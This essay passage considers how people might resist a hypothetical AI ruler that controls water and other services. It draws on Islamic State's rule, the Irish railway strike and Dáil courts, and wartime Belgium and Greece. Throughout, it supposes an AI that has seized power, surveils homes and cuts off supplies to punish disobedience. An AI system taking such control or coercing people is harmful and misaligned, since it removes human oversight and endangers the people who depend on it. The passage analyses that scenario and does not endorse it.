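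People may have exaggerated their resistance after Islamic State's defeat. But they answered the survey privately on digital devices, and most said the group had improved some things, which someone trying to look like a resister would have reason to deny. Knuppe (2024) sorts civilians' responses to the group into flight, cooperation, neutrality and resistance. The survey suggests that one person could combine several of these, perhaps by paying the group's tax and playing forbidden music at home.

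This disobedience did not remove Islamic State, which lost the city to the Iraqi army and its allies after a nine-month battle. Much of the disobedience also depended on people being able to hide it indoors. An AI ruler with a microphone in every home could detect far more of it, though it might not care whether people smoked. Disobedience would be a problem for the AI only if people refused to do something it needed.

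Open resistance seems to require organisation as well as anger. In *Confronting the Caliphate*, Svensson and Finnbogason (2019) compared a territory in Mali, where people resisted jihadist rule collectively and without violence, with two jihadist-ruled territories elsewhere, where people did not. They argue that such resistance is more likely when rulers impose themselves by force and when organisations exist that can mobilise people. Three cases cannot establish this, but Ireland fits the pattern because the Dáil's courts drew on party clubs, trades councils and parish clergy. Organisations formed before an AI took power might be among the resisters' most valuable assets, and among the first things the AI would try to break up.

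### What people might want besides services

Resisters could offer people a say in decisions. Irish communities had one when they chose their parish judges, and most people in the surveys on AI government wanted humans to keep making the rules. An AI ruler could hold elections too, but everyone would know that it could ignore the results. But resisters could offer a vote only on things they controlled, so a vote on how to share water would have little effect while the AI controlled the pumps.

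They might also help people whom the AI had punished unfairly. They could not order the AI to reconnect a house, but they could make the punishment less harmful. During the Irish war, a charity called the White Cross paid many nationalist families who had lost a wage earner. Rigney's *Railwaymen's Munitions Strike 1920* describes a £115,000 fund that supported about 1,500 railwaymen and dockers who had lost their jobs for refusing to handle British military traffic.

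Neighbours could insure one another against an AI in the same way. If 100 households each gave up 1 per cent of their water, they could fully supply one household that the AI had cut off. This would protect people well against occasional mistakes, but poorly if the AI cut off half the street. The AI could also make sharing water an offence, so that donors would risk losing their own supply.

A shared identity can lead people to take such risks for strangers. More than 276,000 people bought bonds the Dáil sold in America in 1920, and Adams notes that 76 per cent of them bought only the cheapest, at $10. Buyers knew they would be repaid only if the republic won international recognition. An IRA volunteer recalled that buying a bond let sympathisers identify themselves with Irish freedom. People ruled by an AI might come to feel a similar loyalty to one another as fellow humans.

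But people who oppose the same ruler can disagree about who should replace it. *Antidote to Civil War?* contrasts Belgium and Greece during the Second World War. Belgium's elected government went into exile in London and remained a symbol of legal continuity that encouraged resistance at home. In Greece, the exiled king's government and the communist-led resistance each denied the other's right to rule, and their rivalry contributed to a civil war. People resisting an AI ruler would be stronger if the population already accepted some human government as the rightful one.

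Protection in case the AI later cut off supplies would appeal most directly to someone who depended on it for water and could not fully trust it to continue. Suppose the chance that it will stop supplying water for good is 1 per cent a year. A parent might ignore that risk this year, but over twenty years it adds up to about 18 per cent. Resisters who were quietly building a fallback supply would offer the parent protection that even a perfectly run AI system could not.

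However, people might agree that they need a fallback and still not build one. If helping the resisters carries a 5 per cent chance of losing the water this year, waiting is safer, and it will look just as safe next year. Each family would also prefer its neighbours to take the risk.

A vote, sympathetic neighbours or a flag would not be enough to justify open defiance for most people who depend on the AI for water. Irish councils could defy Britain because they had their own income. The resisters' offers would probably work better on people who had some stored water or had already lost their supply. They might also persuade many others to do something less dangerous, such as not reporting a secret meeting, and resisters may need only that from most people.

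### Making order unreliable

If people obey a ruler because its order is dependable, its opponents have a reason to make that order fail. Insurgents have long tried to show that a government cannot keep the roads open or protect the people who work for it. The strategy can expose a ruler's weakness, but it also makes daily life harder for the people whose support the insurgents want.

The Irish railway strike of 1920 is a peaceful example. From May, railwaymen refused to carry armed British troops or munitions. Ó Drisceoil's *Passive Resistance* reports that the British commander called this "a serious set-back". The strike also added to civilians' hardship as the authorities dismissed workers and closed lines. The government then threatened to shut the entire railway, which the country needed to distribute food. The unions ended the strike in December. University College Cork attributes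 their decision partly to "hardening moderate opinion".

Britain had found a service it could make conditional on obedience. The strikers had no alternative to the railways, whereas the councils could fall back on the rates. But the threat exposed the government to political criticism. Hansard (1920), the record of British parliamentary debates, includes an MP's question about whether letting the railways stop would mean abandoning a primary function of civilised government. An AI ruler that didn't answer to voters might not mind that criticism.

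Disruption can fail even when it hurts the ruler. An attack on a shared water system, like Ruler B's random violence in the earlier example, harms families whether or not they obey, including the resisters' own relatives, so it gives nobody a reason to change sides. It may even give people a reason to inform on the resisters, because catching them would bring the water back.

People might blame the AI instead if they thought it had provoked the attack or could easily repair the damage. But the AI could blame its own faults on sabotage, and it could give its own machines priority for power while homes went without. The strategy is open to moral as well as practical objections, because those most likely to die in a power failure would be hospital patients and others who depend on electricity, few of whom would have had any part in the conflict.

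Irish republicans did better when they disrupted something they could replace. They helped to empty the British courts, but they needed only a curate and a barn to open a court of their own, so a farmer with a boundary dispute still had somewhere to go. Resisters who interrupted an AI-run water supply before they had one of their own would leave people without water.
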